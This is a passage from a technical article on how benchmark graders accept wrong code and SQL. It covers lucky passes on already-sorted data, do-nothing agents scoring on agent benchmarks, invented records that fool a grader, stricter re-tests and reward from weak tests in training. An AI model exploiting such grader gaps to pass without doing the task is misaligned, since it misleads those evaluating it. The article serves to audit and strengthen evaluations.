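3. Generate a random database with the right tables and columns. Fill each table after the tables it refers to, so that the references between them are valid. Mix in constants from the reference query and values close to them, such as 35 if the query mentions 34.
4. Run the reference and all remaining neighbours on this database. If any neighbour returns a different result from the reference, add the database to the suite and cross that neighbour off.
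5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 1,000 databases.

The method greedily keeps every database that exposes a new neighbour and does not search afterwards for a smaller set. A model's query fails if its result differs from the reference query's result on any database in the suite.

The researchers applied this to Spider's development set, with an average of 94 neighbours per reference query. Spider's own databases failed to expose 5% of the neighbours. After 1,000 random databases, less than 1% remained undetected, with little improvement after the first 600. The suites contain 42 databases per question on average. Building them took about a week on 16 processors. Running the reference queries on all of them takes 75 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

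Most of the remaining neighbours aren't wrong. For example, one replaces `HAVING COUNT(*) > 1` with `HAVING COUNT(*) != 1`, which means the same because a group always has at least one row. Testers say that a database kills a mutant if the mutant and the reference return different results on it. A mutant that no database can kill is usually called an equivalent mutant (Grange, 2024, *Integrating database exercises into the database itself*). When a mutant survives, someone has to work out whether it is equivalent or the data are too weak to kill it.

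Step 1 drops parts of the query, so one neighbour is the query without ORDER BY. Spider's comparator checks row order when the reference contains ORDER BY, so this neighbour will fail on nearly every random table with five or more players.

Random data can still miss a missing sort or a missing sort key in several situations:

- **Few rows pass the filter.** If a question selects one player, there is nothing to sort. One query in the ATIS benchmark, which is about flights, has 24 filter conditions, and a random row will hardly ever satisfy all of them.
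- **The engine sorts anyway.** When the task is to list players by their integer id, the neighbour is an equivalent mutant on SQLite, and a thousand databases won't help.
- **Ties are rare.** Suppose the reference sorts by score and then by name, and the neighbour sorts only by score. The generator draws most numbers from a range of about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ values, so two players will seldom have the same score. Without a tie, the second key has no effect.

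Zhong and colleagues describe a similar miss with a query that selects dogs younger than the average age. A database can expose a neighbour that also includes dogs of exactly the average age only if it contains a dog of that age.

A narrow filter can keep random databases from exposing a missing sort. As a rough example, suppose that two rows pass the filter in 1% of random databases, and fewer than two in the rest. The two rows are already in the target order half of the time, so only one database in 200 exposes the missing sort. The chance that none exposes it is $0.995^{100} \approx 61\%$ for 100 databases and $0.995^{1000} \approx 0.7\%$ for 1,000. An auditor can avoid running so many databases by adding two rows that pass the filter and storing them in the wrong order.

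The overall percentage can also hide the problem. With 94 neighbours, a suite that catches every one except the query without ORDER BY still catches 98.9%. An audit for lucky passes should therefore report that neighbour's result separately.

Ready-made mutation tools may not produce sorting errors at all. According to Grange, the tool XDATA changes join types, filter conditions and aggregations, a list that doesn't include sorting. Before relying on such a tool, the auditor should check that it removes an `ORDER BY`, drops the last sort key and replaces a key with another column. The last of these changes would have revealed that `ORDER BY name` passes on the players fixture.

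### Property checks for sorting

A property check is another way to allow for ties. It tests whether the output has the right relation to the input, without comparing it with a reference output. For an input $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an output $y_1, \dots, y_m$, a sort in ascending order has two properties:

- The output is ordered: $y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_m$.
- The output is a permutation of the input: it contains the same items, each the same number of times.

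Each property alone lets wrong programs through. These are the results for the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Program | Output | Ordered? | Permutation of the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return []` | empty list | yes | no |
| `return [min(x)] * len(x)` | 1, 1, 1 | yes | no |
| `return sorted(set(x))` | 1, 3 | yes | no |
| `return x` | 3, 1, 3 | no | yes |
| `return sorted(x)` | 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes |

But if the input is [1, 3, 3], the output of `return x` has both properties, because a correct sorter would return the same list. A property check therefore needs unsorted input as much as any other test does.

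Brown University's *Sortacle*, an exercise for an introductory computer science course, teaches this kind of check. Students receive functions that are supposed to sort people by age, and have to write a program that decides whether each function works. Their program needs a generator of random lists and a function, `is-valid`, that decides whether a given output is a sorted version of a given input. People of the same age may appear in any order.

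According to the exercise's section "Testing the Tester", the test cases for such a checker are themselves programs. Students need only one correct sorter but should write several wrong ones. The instructions include a correct sorter with five examples. A function that returns its input unchanged would pass three of them: the empty list, a single person, and two people already in order of age.

According to the exercise, a checker with random inputs may also catch a fault in one run and miss it in the next. This depends heavily on the length of the lists. Lists of no people or one person are always sorted. If all the ages in each list differ, a do-nothing function passes half the time when the checker tries one list each of length 0, 1 and 2. Adding one list each of length 3, 4 and 5 lowers the chance to 1 in 34,560.

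Wrenn, Nelson and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing*, examined 205 student submissions from three years of this exercise. They split the permutation property in two, same size and same elements, and wrote tests that broke one property at a time. For example, an output with seven copies of a person whom the input lists four times has the same elements in the right order, but the wrong size. Three submissions failed a basic test. Of the other 202, these numbers made each mistake:

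| Mistake in the student's checker | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Accepts an output with different people | 34 |
| Accepts an output of a different size | 16 |
| Accepts an output in the wrong order | 4 |
| Rejects a correct output when ages tie | 1 |

Some submissions contained more than one mistake, and 152 contained none. Nearly all the students checked the order, but more of them made mistakes when checking that the output was a permutation of the input. Eleven checked that nobody was missing from the list but not that nobody had been added, and six made the opposite mistake. The students were mostly in their first semester at a selective university, so the rates may not apply to professional test authors, but an auditor can expect the same kinds of mistake.

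Testing a grader with programs that each break only one property isn't always enough. *Automated, Targeted Testing of Property-Based Testing Predicates* (Nelson, Rivera et al., 2021) found that some students' checkers went wrong only when an output broke several properties at once. As an artificial example, a checker that returns `is_ordered == is_permutation` rejects every output that breaks exactly one of the two properties but accepts an output that breaks both. The wrong programs should therefore include some with two faults, such as one that drops an item and leaves the rest unsorted.

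### Tests for agents

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps, for example by editing files or using a website. Its input is a starting state, such as a code repository or a shop's database, and the grader usually inspects the final state. If the starting state already satisfies the grader, an agent that does nothing passes, just as a program that omits a required sort passes when its input rows are already sorted.

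For tasks that ask for a bug fix, the remedy is a test that fails before the patch and passes after it. If the agent has to repair a ranking function that doesn't sort, a test that uses the original players fixture will pass even before the patch. Running the tests on the unpatched code would expose the problem.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) states the same requirement for tasks on a computer desktop. Write $e$ for the score that the evaluator gives, $s_0$ for the starting state, $s^+$ for a solved state and $s_1^-, s_2^-, \dots$ for states that are wrong in some way. The evaluator is acceptable only if

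$$e(s_0) = 0, \qquad e(s^+) = 1, \qquad e(s_k^-) < 1 \text{ for every } k.$$

A language model writes the evaluators, and a program runs them on all these states. If an evaluator gives a wrong score, the model receives the evidence and tries again. After two failed repairs, the program discards the task.

*Veritas* (2026) applies a similar check to existing benchmarks. It runs each official grader on the reference solution, on a solution that does nothing, and on deliberately damaged versions of the reference. On 138 tasks that ask for a patch, the empty patch and the damaged ones failed every time. In a benchmark that compares databases, doing nothing received full marks on 23 tasks, because the correct final database was the unchanged one and the grader didn't require the agent to tell the user anything.

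Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in τ-bench, where agents act as customer service staff. Some customers ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that returned nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

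New data won't fix these tasks, because leaving the database unchanged is part of the correct answer. The grader has to check something else that a competent agent would do, such as telling the customer that the ticket can't be changed. Publishing a do-nothing agent's score next to the models' scores can also help. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that an agent that sends a fixed, uninformative reply and stops passed none of 397 tasks. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) checks before any model runs that an agent can't complete a task by finishing immediately.

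Empty output can also score points when the grader checks form instead of content. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to summarise a book chapter but stopped after reading the file. The grader gave the empty summary a perfect score, although its own validity check had marked the submission invalid.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case in its own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which asks agents to collect and clean trade records. The grader compared the number of records with the number the agent had reported, never with the true records. An empty data file with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. The invented records showed that the grader did not check the records' content, whereas the empty file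 alone would have suggested that it scored too leniently.

A grader that rejects the do-nothing agent can still accept work that is nearly right. *Screen2Bench* (2026), which turns screen recordings into tasks, tests its own tasks and those of a baseline method by replaying a correct sequence of actions with one action missing or one value changed. The grader must reject the result. No task from either method started out solved, so the do-nothing check would have found no problem. But the grader accepted a wrong result on 32 of the baseline's 40 faulty tasks. It accepted incomplete work on 27 tasks and a wrong value on 29.

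*Veritas* reports similar results for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A solution that did nothing failed every task that the researchers could check, but the official tests accepted 44 of 133 damaged solutions. Fifteen of these had the same effect as the reference, so they were equivalent mutants. The other 29 had a different effect, though some of the differences may have been harmless.

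The grader should also be run on the reference solution. A grader that rejects everything will reject every wrong program, so those rejections mean little until the reference solution has passed. On 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, the reference solution failed the task's own tests in the researchers' environment.

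## How often automatic checks accept wrong code

Testing a grader on deliberately damaged programs reveals which faults it misses. But how many wrong solutions it accepts in practice also depends on what models submit, so researchers measure this by regrading solutions that models submitted to a benchmark, using a stricter check.

### Three ways to count false positives

Suppose models submit $N$ solutions, the grader accepts $A$ of them, and a stricter check shows that $W$ of those $A$ are wrong. Papers report this result in three ways that are easy to confuse. The last column below uses figures from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which re-graded the patches of 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real Python repositories.

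| Quantity | Formula | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted solutions that are wrong | $W/A$ | 2,184 / 11,041 = 19.8% |
| Share of all solutions that are wrongly accepted | $W/N$ | 2,184 / 15,000 = 14.6% |
| Fall in the average score | old score − new score | 73.6% − 59.0% = 14.6 points |

The last two agree here because the stricter check only adds rejections. If it also accepts $R$ correct solutions that the old grader had rejected, the score falls by only $(W-R)/N$, or rises if $R > W$.

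A fall in percentage points differs from a fall in per cent. A drop from 73.6% to 59.0% is 14.6 percentage points, or 19.8% of the original score, so "scores fell by 15 points" and "scores fell by a fifth" can describe the same result.

None of the three quantities depends on the tests alone, so a rate measured on one model's solutions doesn't apply to another's. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and one wrong program in ten. If a model writes 80 correct programs out of 100, the tests accept those 80 and 2 wrong ones, so 2.4% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a weaker model writes only 20 correct programs out of 100, the same tests accept 8 wrong ones, and the share rises to 28.6%.

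### Re-tests of SWE-bench

A SWE-bench task gives an agent a code repository and a description of a problem. The tests come from the developers' fix, so they check whether that fix works. The developers had no reason to write tests that would catch every incorrect fix someone else might try.

In one task from the web framework Django, the agent has to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed, because the only password in the test was already text. This resembles a lucky pass because the input was already in the form that the missing step should have produced.

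To find such gaps, they strengthened the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for code that the reference fix affects but the existing tests don't run. The second stage produced plausible-looking mutants of the reference fix that passed the original tests, and a model wrote new tests to reject the wrong ones. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks, compared with 2% in an earlier project, UTBoost.

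The two projects give very different pictures of the same agents:

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 76.8% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 63.8% |

Under the stronger tests, the leading agent lost 16.6 points and dropped to fifth place, although UTBoost's results suggested that its original score was about right. A re-test may find few errors because its tests are too weak to detect them.

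Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues loosened tests that depended on details of the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. They had three language models vote on whether each mutant was equivalent to the reference, and loosened any test that rejected an equivalent mutant. Any correct patch that the final tests still reject counts towards the 19.8%, so the true share of wrong patches could be somewhat lower.

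*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points to a simpler cause of inflated scores, which is that SWE-bench's validation skipped test files the developers' fix had not changed. A patch could therefore break a test in one of those files and still pass.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. The best agent scored only 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro when Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 of its tasks, yet they could strengthen the tests about as often as on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% are broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to an agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to human engineers. These are shares of tasks, so they can't be compared with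 the 19.8% above, because a task with a weak test may have received only correct solutions.

The audit's other main categories, such as overly strict tests, mostly make good solutions fail. SWE-bench Verified has this problem too. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. Yu and colleagues re-graded only patches that had passed, so their corrected scores still include this error.

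### EvalPlus and programming contests

EvalPlus, an early re-test of this kind from 2023, covers the small Python tasks in HumanEval. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs per task. A program then produced many more by type-aware mutation, which changes a value to suit its type, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The researchers ran the model's program and a reference program on every input and compared the outputs. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1.

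Pass rates fell by up to 19.3% in relative terms when a model had one randomly sampled attempt at each task, and by up to 28.9% when it had 100 attempts and needed only one to pass. GPT-4's pass rate, for example, fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, a drop of 12.2 points, or 13.8% of its original score. With 100 attempts, the relative fall no longer equals the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because a task still counts as solved if at least one attempt still passes.

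EvalPlus wasn't designed to look for accidental order. None of its basic mutations for lists rearranges the items. Removing an item from a sorted list leaves it sorted, and so does adding 1 to an item in an ascending list of distinct whole numbers. Inserting an item may break the order, but otherwise whether the tests include unsorted lists depends largely on whether ChatGPT's original inputs were unsorted. The extra test that exposed the fault in HumanEval's problem 58 did so because it used larger values.

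Liu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a smaller set of tests. Tests chosen to cover every branch of the reference code lowered GPT-4's score only to 86.0%. Tests chosen because they had caught other models' wrong programs lowered it to 78.7%, close to its score on the full set. Coverage is especially unhelpful for catching a missing sort, because an input that is already sorted can run every line of the faulty program and still produce the right output.

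Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference programs (11%). One program rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because it was missing a pair of brackets, and none of HumanEval's own tests had revealed the error.

For programming contests, researchers can compare a benchmark's tests with official verdicts. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, built HardTests, a collection of 26,600 contest problems with generated tests. To check the tests, they collected programs from three models on 1,253 problems and from human contestants on 800. They ran these programs on official tests or used the contest site's verdicts, and did the same comparison for two older data sets, TACO and CodeContests. These are the shares of accepted programs that were wrong:

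| Author of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 39.0% | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 29.9% | 38.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.3% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
| Human contestants | 18.5% | 22.1% | 20.9% |

The models are old, and the weakest one has the highest share of wrong programs among those that TACO's and CodeContests' tests accepted. The averages give four levels of difficulty equal weight, although few programs pass on the hardest problems. At that level, 82.2% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong, compared with 44.1% of those that passed HardTests' tests. For human-written programs, the share of accepted programs that were wrong was slightly higher with HardTests than with TACO. But HardTests rejected only 7% of the correct ones, compared with 19% for TACO.

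Contest rules also count a program as wrong if it is too slow. Slowness accounted for 30.0% of the models' incorrect programs and has nothing to do with row order, so an auditor can't read the table as a measure of wrong output.

The choice of wrong programs matters even when researchers measure the tests directly. For *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 9,347 wrong contest programs for 877 problems. They recorded which official tests each program failed, then picked programs whose failures overlapped as little as possible. They also left out programs that failed more than 80% of the tests. The best generated tests caught about 60% of this selection. Because the selection excludes the easy cases, the remaining 40% is not an estimate of how often tests accept ordinary wrong code.

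Both contest studies use official tests to decide which programs are wrong. If the tests for a problem contain only sorted lists, a program that omits the required sort counts as correct, and neither study can detect the lucky pass.

### Training on weak tests

Tests also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a reward. He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 contest problems. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. They ran the training once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests, keeping the problems and settings the same, and measured the results on 105 other problems:

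| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with TACO's tests made the model slightly worse on a single attempt. Training with HardTests improved single-attempt results by about one problem out of 105, which is too small to mean much. The gain within ten attempts was nine problems, which is more convincing, although it comes from a single comparison on a small set. TACO's tests also reject more correct programs than HardTests does, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from rewarding wrong programs.

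He and colleagues also tried a simpler form of training, in which the model learns from examples of its own earlier solutions. They used HardTests to choose 4,989 solutions that passed, 4,989 that failed, or one per problem at random:

| Training examples | Solved with one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Solutions that failed | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |
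| Solutions that passed | 36.0% | 60.0% |

All three sets of solutions lowered the score on a single attempt, but the passing solutions lowered it least and gave the best result within ten attempts. The random solutions lowered the single-attempt score more than the failed solutions did, so the effect of wrong examples doesn't depend only on their number.

Neither experiment separated missing sorts from other errors. But under the reward rule, a program without the sort earns the same reward as a correct one if the training inputs are already in the target order. The reward then doesn't favor including the sort, and the model may learn to leave it out.

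### Searching for a database that separates two SQL queries

For SQL, researchers can search for data on which two queries differ instead of hoping that a larger test database will contain it. SpotIt, the tool by Klopfenstein and colleagues, does this with a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. One query selects ids above 1 and another selects ids above 2. For a table with a single row and an unknown id $x$, the results differ if

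$$x > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad x \le 2.$$

The solver finds $x = 2$, and the queries return different results on a table with that one row. For longer queries, SpotIt writes out similar conditions for every step, starting with one row per table and going up to five. When it finds a candidate database, it runs both queries there in a real engine to confirm that the results differ. If it finds no candidate, the queries are known to be equivalent only for tables of up to five rows.

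Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to the queries that ten systems had written for BIRD and that BIRD's own check had accepted. The paper's introduction gives the fall in accuracy as 11.3% to 14.2%, while its results table gives 9.8 to 13.5 points, or 10.2 to 14.3 points when the researchers also tried each database on the other systems' queries. CSC-32B fell from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth.

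That fall corresponds to 207 queries, or about 19% of the system's accepted queries. But a query can differ from the reference and still be right. The researchers examined a random sample of 50 such queries from CSC-32B. The model's query was the main problem in only 26% of them. In 10% the question was ambiguous, and in the rest the reference was at fault. If the same proportions hold for all 207, about 54 queries were wrong, or roughly 5% of those accepted. The sample is small, so this estimate is rough.

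On 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that passed BIRD's check but differed from the reference under SpotIt. The reference was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in 2. When every system disagrees with the reference, an auditor should check the reference first.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by having SQL experts check the questions and references. Counting ambiguous questions as errors, they found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, and in 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public references. When they corrected 100 BIRD examples and re-graded 16 systems, the scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place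 to first. A stricter comparison with the old references would have lowered its score.

### Whether SpotIt can detect a missing ORDER BY

SpotIt uses BIRD's set comparison, which ignores row order, so two queries that differ only in a final ORDER BY without a LIMIT give matching results on every database. SpotIt would therefore accept `SELECT name FROM players` as equivalent to the players reference. The final run in a real engine uses the same comparison, so it wouldn't catch the difference either.

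As with BIRD's own check, a LIMIT can reveal a missing sort. For a top-three question, a table of four players is enough if the best three aren't stored first. But when SpotIt's tables have at most five rows, a top-five or top-ten query on a single table returns every row whether or not it sorts, so SpotIt can't detect the missing sort.

The solver also handles sorting less precisely than other operations. In one case from Klopfenstein and colleagues, two posts tie because neither has a recorded view count. The solver put one post first, but SQLite returned the other, so the supposed difference between the queries disappeared. SpotIt doesn't support window functions such as `RANK`, so it leaves out other queries in which order matters.

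The follow-up tool SpotIt+, by Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), still compares results as sets by default, but users can change this. Comparing them as lists should reveal a missing final sort, since two rows in the wrong order would be enough to expose it. The published scores use sets, so they include no cases caught this way.

SpotIt+ is meant to find more realistic databases than SpotIt, which may distinguish two queries using data that would never occur, such as a football team with no recorded speed in a column that is always filled. Tremante and colleagues therefore extract rules from BIRD's databases, for example that a column is never empty or contains only certain categories. A language model then discards rules that seem to hold only by chance in the sample and widens ranges that are too narrow. This left 1,916 of the 6,264 rules.

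This last step matters because a sample can lack the value that exposes a fault. One question was which districts had an average income above 8,000 and at most 9,000. The reference query used `BETWEEN`, which wrongly includes 8,000, while the model's query excluded it. The lowest income in the database was 8,110, so a rule taken directly from the data would have ruled out 8,000, the only value that could reveal the difference.

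The same paper reports that the ten systems' scores fell by 6.1 to 8.8 points with the realistic rules and by 8.7 to 12.5 points without them. About 30% of the differences that SpotIt found therefore depended on data that the rules exclude. Requiring realistic data could also hide lucky passes. If a rule required order dates to rise with the id, as they do in many real tables, every database the tool tried would keep the accidental order. SpotIt+ has five types of rule, and none of them requires this.

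### DataFrame code that passes its own tests

A model that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both. *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 tasks on DataFrames, which are tables that a program manipulates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a plan, a program and tests for each task, and the researchers then compared the program's output with a hidden reference. They tried three procedures: a single attempt, revision after test failures, and revision after an audit of the plan, the program and the tests.

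| Procedure | Passed its own tests | Matched the reference | False passes among all runs | False passes among runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 22 of 30 | 0 | 73.3% | 100% |
| Revision after test failures | 29 of 30 | 0 | 96.7% | 100% |
| Revision after an audit | 30 of 30 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

After revision, the programs passed more of their own tests, but none matched the reference. The paper's false-pass rate is the share of all runs that are false passes, so it rose with the pass rate even though every passing run was already a false pass before revision.

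These figures overstate how often the code was wrong, because the hidden reference required details that the task didn't mention. In one task, the tests expected a column called `total_sales`, but the reference called it `sum(sales)`. Different column names were the main mismatch in 15 of the 30 programs from the audit procedure. But correcting the names alone produced a genuine match in only two, so most also differed in other ways. Some of those differences were real mistakes. One program from a later run used the wrong sales column and made monthly sales about 50 times too high.

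The comparison ignored row order. The researchers confirmed this by rearranging the rows in three reference outputs, and the comparison accepted all three. A program that returned the right rows in the wrong order would have counted as a match, so the study doesn't measure how often the programs missed a requested sort.

The researchers looked for tests whose data couldn't distinguish right from wrong code, the broader problem behind a lucky pass. The falsely passing programs violated 39 requirements in the single-attempt procedure and 52 in the audit procedure. The researchers attributed none of the 39 missed violations and 3 of the 52 to such data. More often, no test checked the requirement at all. The study covers one model and 30 tasks, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

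### How many of these errors come from input order

None of these studies reports what share of its false positives came from the order of the input:

| Re-test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| SWE-ABS | how many of the 2,184 rejected patches relied on the order of their input |
| EvalPlus | how many faults resemble the one in HumanEval's problem 58 |
| HardTests | why each wrongly accepted program was wrong |
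| SpotIt and SpotIt+ | missing final sorts without a LIMIT, which a set comparison can't detect |
| DataFrame study | whether programs returned rows in the requested order |

The measurements in earlier sections don't show how often graders accept wrong code because of the input's original order. The distilled test suites for Spider caught many kinds of artificial faults, but the published total doesn't count missing ORDER BY clauses separately. The 72 order-related flaky tests that Berndt and colleagues found were faulty tests, not wrong solutions that a grader accepted.

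The totals aren't even an upper limit, because a re-test misses any lucky pass that also passes the second check. SpotIt's drop of 10 to 14 points, for example, includes no query whose only fault is a missing final sort on a full list. Such queries would add to that figure, and there could be none or a great many.

A direct measurement would need stored solutions to tasks in which order matters, a comparator that checks the order, and a valid shuffle of the data. Suppose a benchmark has collected 1,000 solutions, 200 of them for ranking tasks. The grader accepted 150 of those 200, but 12 of the accepted solutions fail only because the data is shuffled. Then 8% of the accepted ranking solutions were lucky passes. Rejecting them would lower the score on ranking tasks by 6 percentage points and the score on the whole benchmark by 1.2. The measurement should also report how many fixtures were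 already in the target order, because a low rate of lucky passes means little if hardly any were.

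## Deciding whether to accept, flag or fail a suspected lucky pass

A rate for a whole benchmark doesn't tell a reviewer what to do with one recorded pass. The reviewer has the task, the submitted code, the fixture and the old verdict, and can reach a decision in four steps:

1. Read the task for an order. It may request one for the result ("from highest to lowest") or need one along the way ("latest score", "running total"). If it does neither, the pass can't be lucky in this sense.
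2. Look for code that establishes the order, and note its keys, its direction and what happens to the rows afterwards. If the task promises sorted input, the code doesn't need a sort.
3. Run the unchanged code on a valid shuffle of the same data, after checking that the reference still gives the right answer there.
4. Choose a verdict: accept, flag or fail.

Steps 2 and 3 catch different faults. A reader can spot a missing sort even if an index puts the results in the right order on every re-run. A re-run can expose a sort that looks correct but has no effect, as in HumanEval's problem 58, where a set discards the order.

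### Why a search for ORDER BY is not enough

A text search seems to offer a shortcut for step 2. Suppose the task is "Who has the highest score?" These five queries all return Ana on the original players table:

| Query | Contains ORDER BY? | Correct? | Result with Dara's row first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name FROM players ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 1` | yes | yes | Ana |
| `SELECT name FROM players WHERE score = (SELECT MAX(score) FROM players)` | no | yes | Ana |
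| `SELECT name FROM players LIMIT 1` | no | no | Dara |
| `SELECT name FROM players ORDER BY name LIMIT 1` | yes | no | Ana |
| `SELECT name FROM (SELECT name FROM players ORDER BY score DESC) LIMIT 1` | yes | not guaranteed | Ana on most engines |

The search wrongly flags the MAX query and misses the query that sorts by name. Shuffling the rows doesn't expose the sort by name either, so the reviewer has to compare the query's sort key with the wording of the task.

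The MAX query can even be the safer of the two correct queries. MAX ignores missing values, but PostgreSQL puts them first in a descending sort by default, so if one player has no recorded score, the first query returns that player.

Searching Python code for "sort" has the same problems. `max(players, key=score)` finds the top scorer without sorting, and a binary search needs no sort if the task guarantees a sorted list. A function can also call `sorted(players)` on one line and return `players` on the next, which returns the input unchanged because `sorted` builds a new list.

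A search can still help a reviewer decide which passes to read first.

### What each verdict is for

A reviewer can accept a lucky pass when the question is a one-off about fixed data. Suppose a club wants to know who won last season. The scores are final, the query returned Ana, and Ana did win. A query that sorted the scores would give the same answer, so the reviewer accepts it but should record that the query isn't fit for reuse. The reviewer also has to know the right answer. A benchmark includes a reference answer, but a club secretary usually doesn't have one.

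Failing a suspected lucky pass makes sense when the code will run again on other data, such as a weekly report or a library function. It also makes sense for most benchmarks, because their scores are meant to show whether a model can write a query that answers the question, and the fixture is only a sample of the data the query might run on. One failed run on shuffled input is enough to fail the code if the task states the order, the shuffle is valid and the reference passes on the same input.

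Flagging is appropriate when the test is too weak to show whether the pass was lucky. The task's wording may leave it unclear whether order matters, or the benchmark may have stored the output but not the code. Sometimes the code has no sort but still passes every re-run, perhaps because the engine reads a sorted index.

| What the review found | One-off answer | Code that will run again |
|---|---|---|
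| The task needs no order, or promises sorted input | accept | accept |
| The code establishes the right order, and the re-run passes | accept | accept |
| No valid sort, and the re-run fails | accept the answer only | fail |
| No valid sort, but every re-run passes | accept the answer only | flag |
| Unclear wording, no stored code or no valid re-run | flag | flag |

Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, argues for a third verdict, "unable to determine", with an example from a software release pipeline. An automatic gate approved releases for about two weeks although one of its parts had run neither of its two checks. The gate counted violations, and a check that doesn't run can't report any. Jeon added the third verdict and compared the number of completed checks with the number expected.

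In Jeon's gate, "unable to determine" blocks the release. A benchmark has less reason to treat a flag as a failure, because that could lower the score of a correct solution. It can report flags separately instead. But as in Jeon's gate, the reviewer can't record a re-run as a pass if it never started or crashed because of the test environment.

In another of Jeon's cases, a report listed four tied rows in a fixed order, as if that order were a property of the data. Jeon suggests asking whether a second run would produce the same result. On SQLite it usually would, even if the order is accidental, so a reviewer who suspects a lucky pass should instead ask whether the code would give the same result if the rows were stored differently.

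### Whether it is fair to fail code on unseen data

A developer whose model loses a pass may object that the solution gave the right answer on the only data it had been given, and that it lost the pass only after the benchmark's data changed.

Shuffling the input is a fair test when the task stated the order of the results. "From highest to lowest score" doesn't depend on which row someone typed in first, so a solution that follows the instruction passes on both the original and the shuffled input. The case for shuffling is even stronger in SQL, because the shuffled table holds the same data as the original.

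The objection holds in some cases. If the task specified that the file was sorted by date, the solution could rely on that. If the new fixture adds ties or missing scores that the task doesn't mention, a failure may be due more to the fixture than to the code. And if the instructions said the code would run once, on the supplied file, the developer can fairly ask for the one-off standard.

Re-testing only one model's solutions is also unfair. If a reviewer shuffles the data for the leader but not for the runner-up, the runner-up keeps its lucky passes. Reviewers should therefore test every model's solutions on the same shuffled fixtures.

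### FLEX

Reading thousands of passes takes a long time, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX*, give a model the question, the database's tables and columns, the benchmark's hints, the reference query and the submitted query. The instructions then depend on whether the two outputs match:

- If they match, the model looks for a query that was right by coincidence. It doesn't see the outputs.
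- If they differ, the model looks for a good reason, such as an ambiguous question or a faulty reference. It sees both outputs.

To test this, Kim and colleagues took 200 queries that two systems had written for BIRD, half with matching outputs and half without. Three of the paper's authors, all with database experience, judged each query and settled their disagreements by discussion. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

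$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of queries on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each accepts a query. Execution accuracy agreed with the experts on 81% of the queries, and chance agreement was 50%, so $\kappa = 0.31/0.5 = 0.62$. The paper reports kappa multiplied by 100, as 62.

With GPT-4o as the judge, FLEX raised this to 87.04:

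| Method | Right when outputs match | Right when outputs differ | Kappa |
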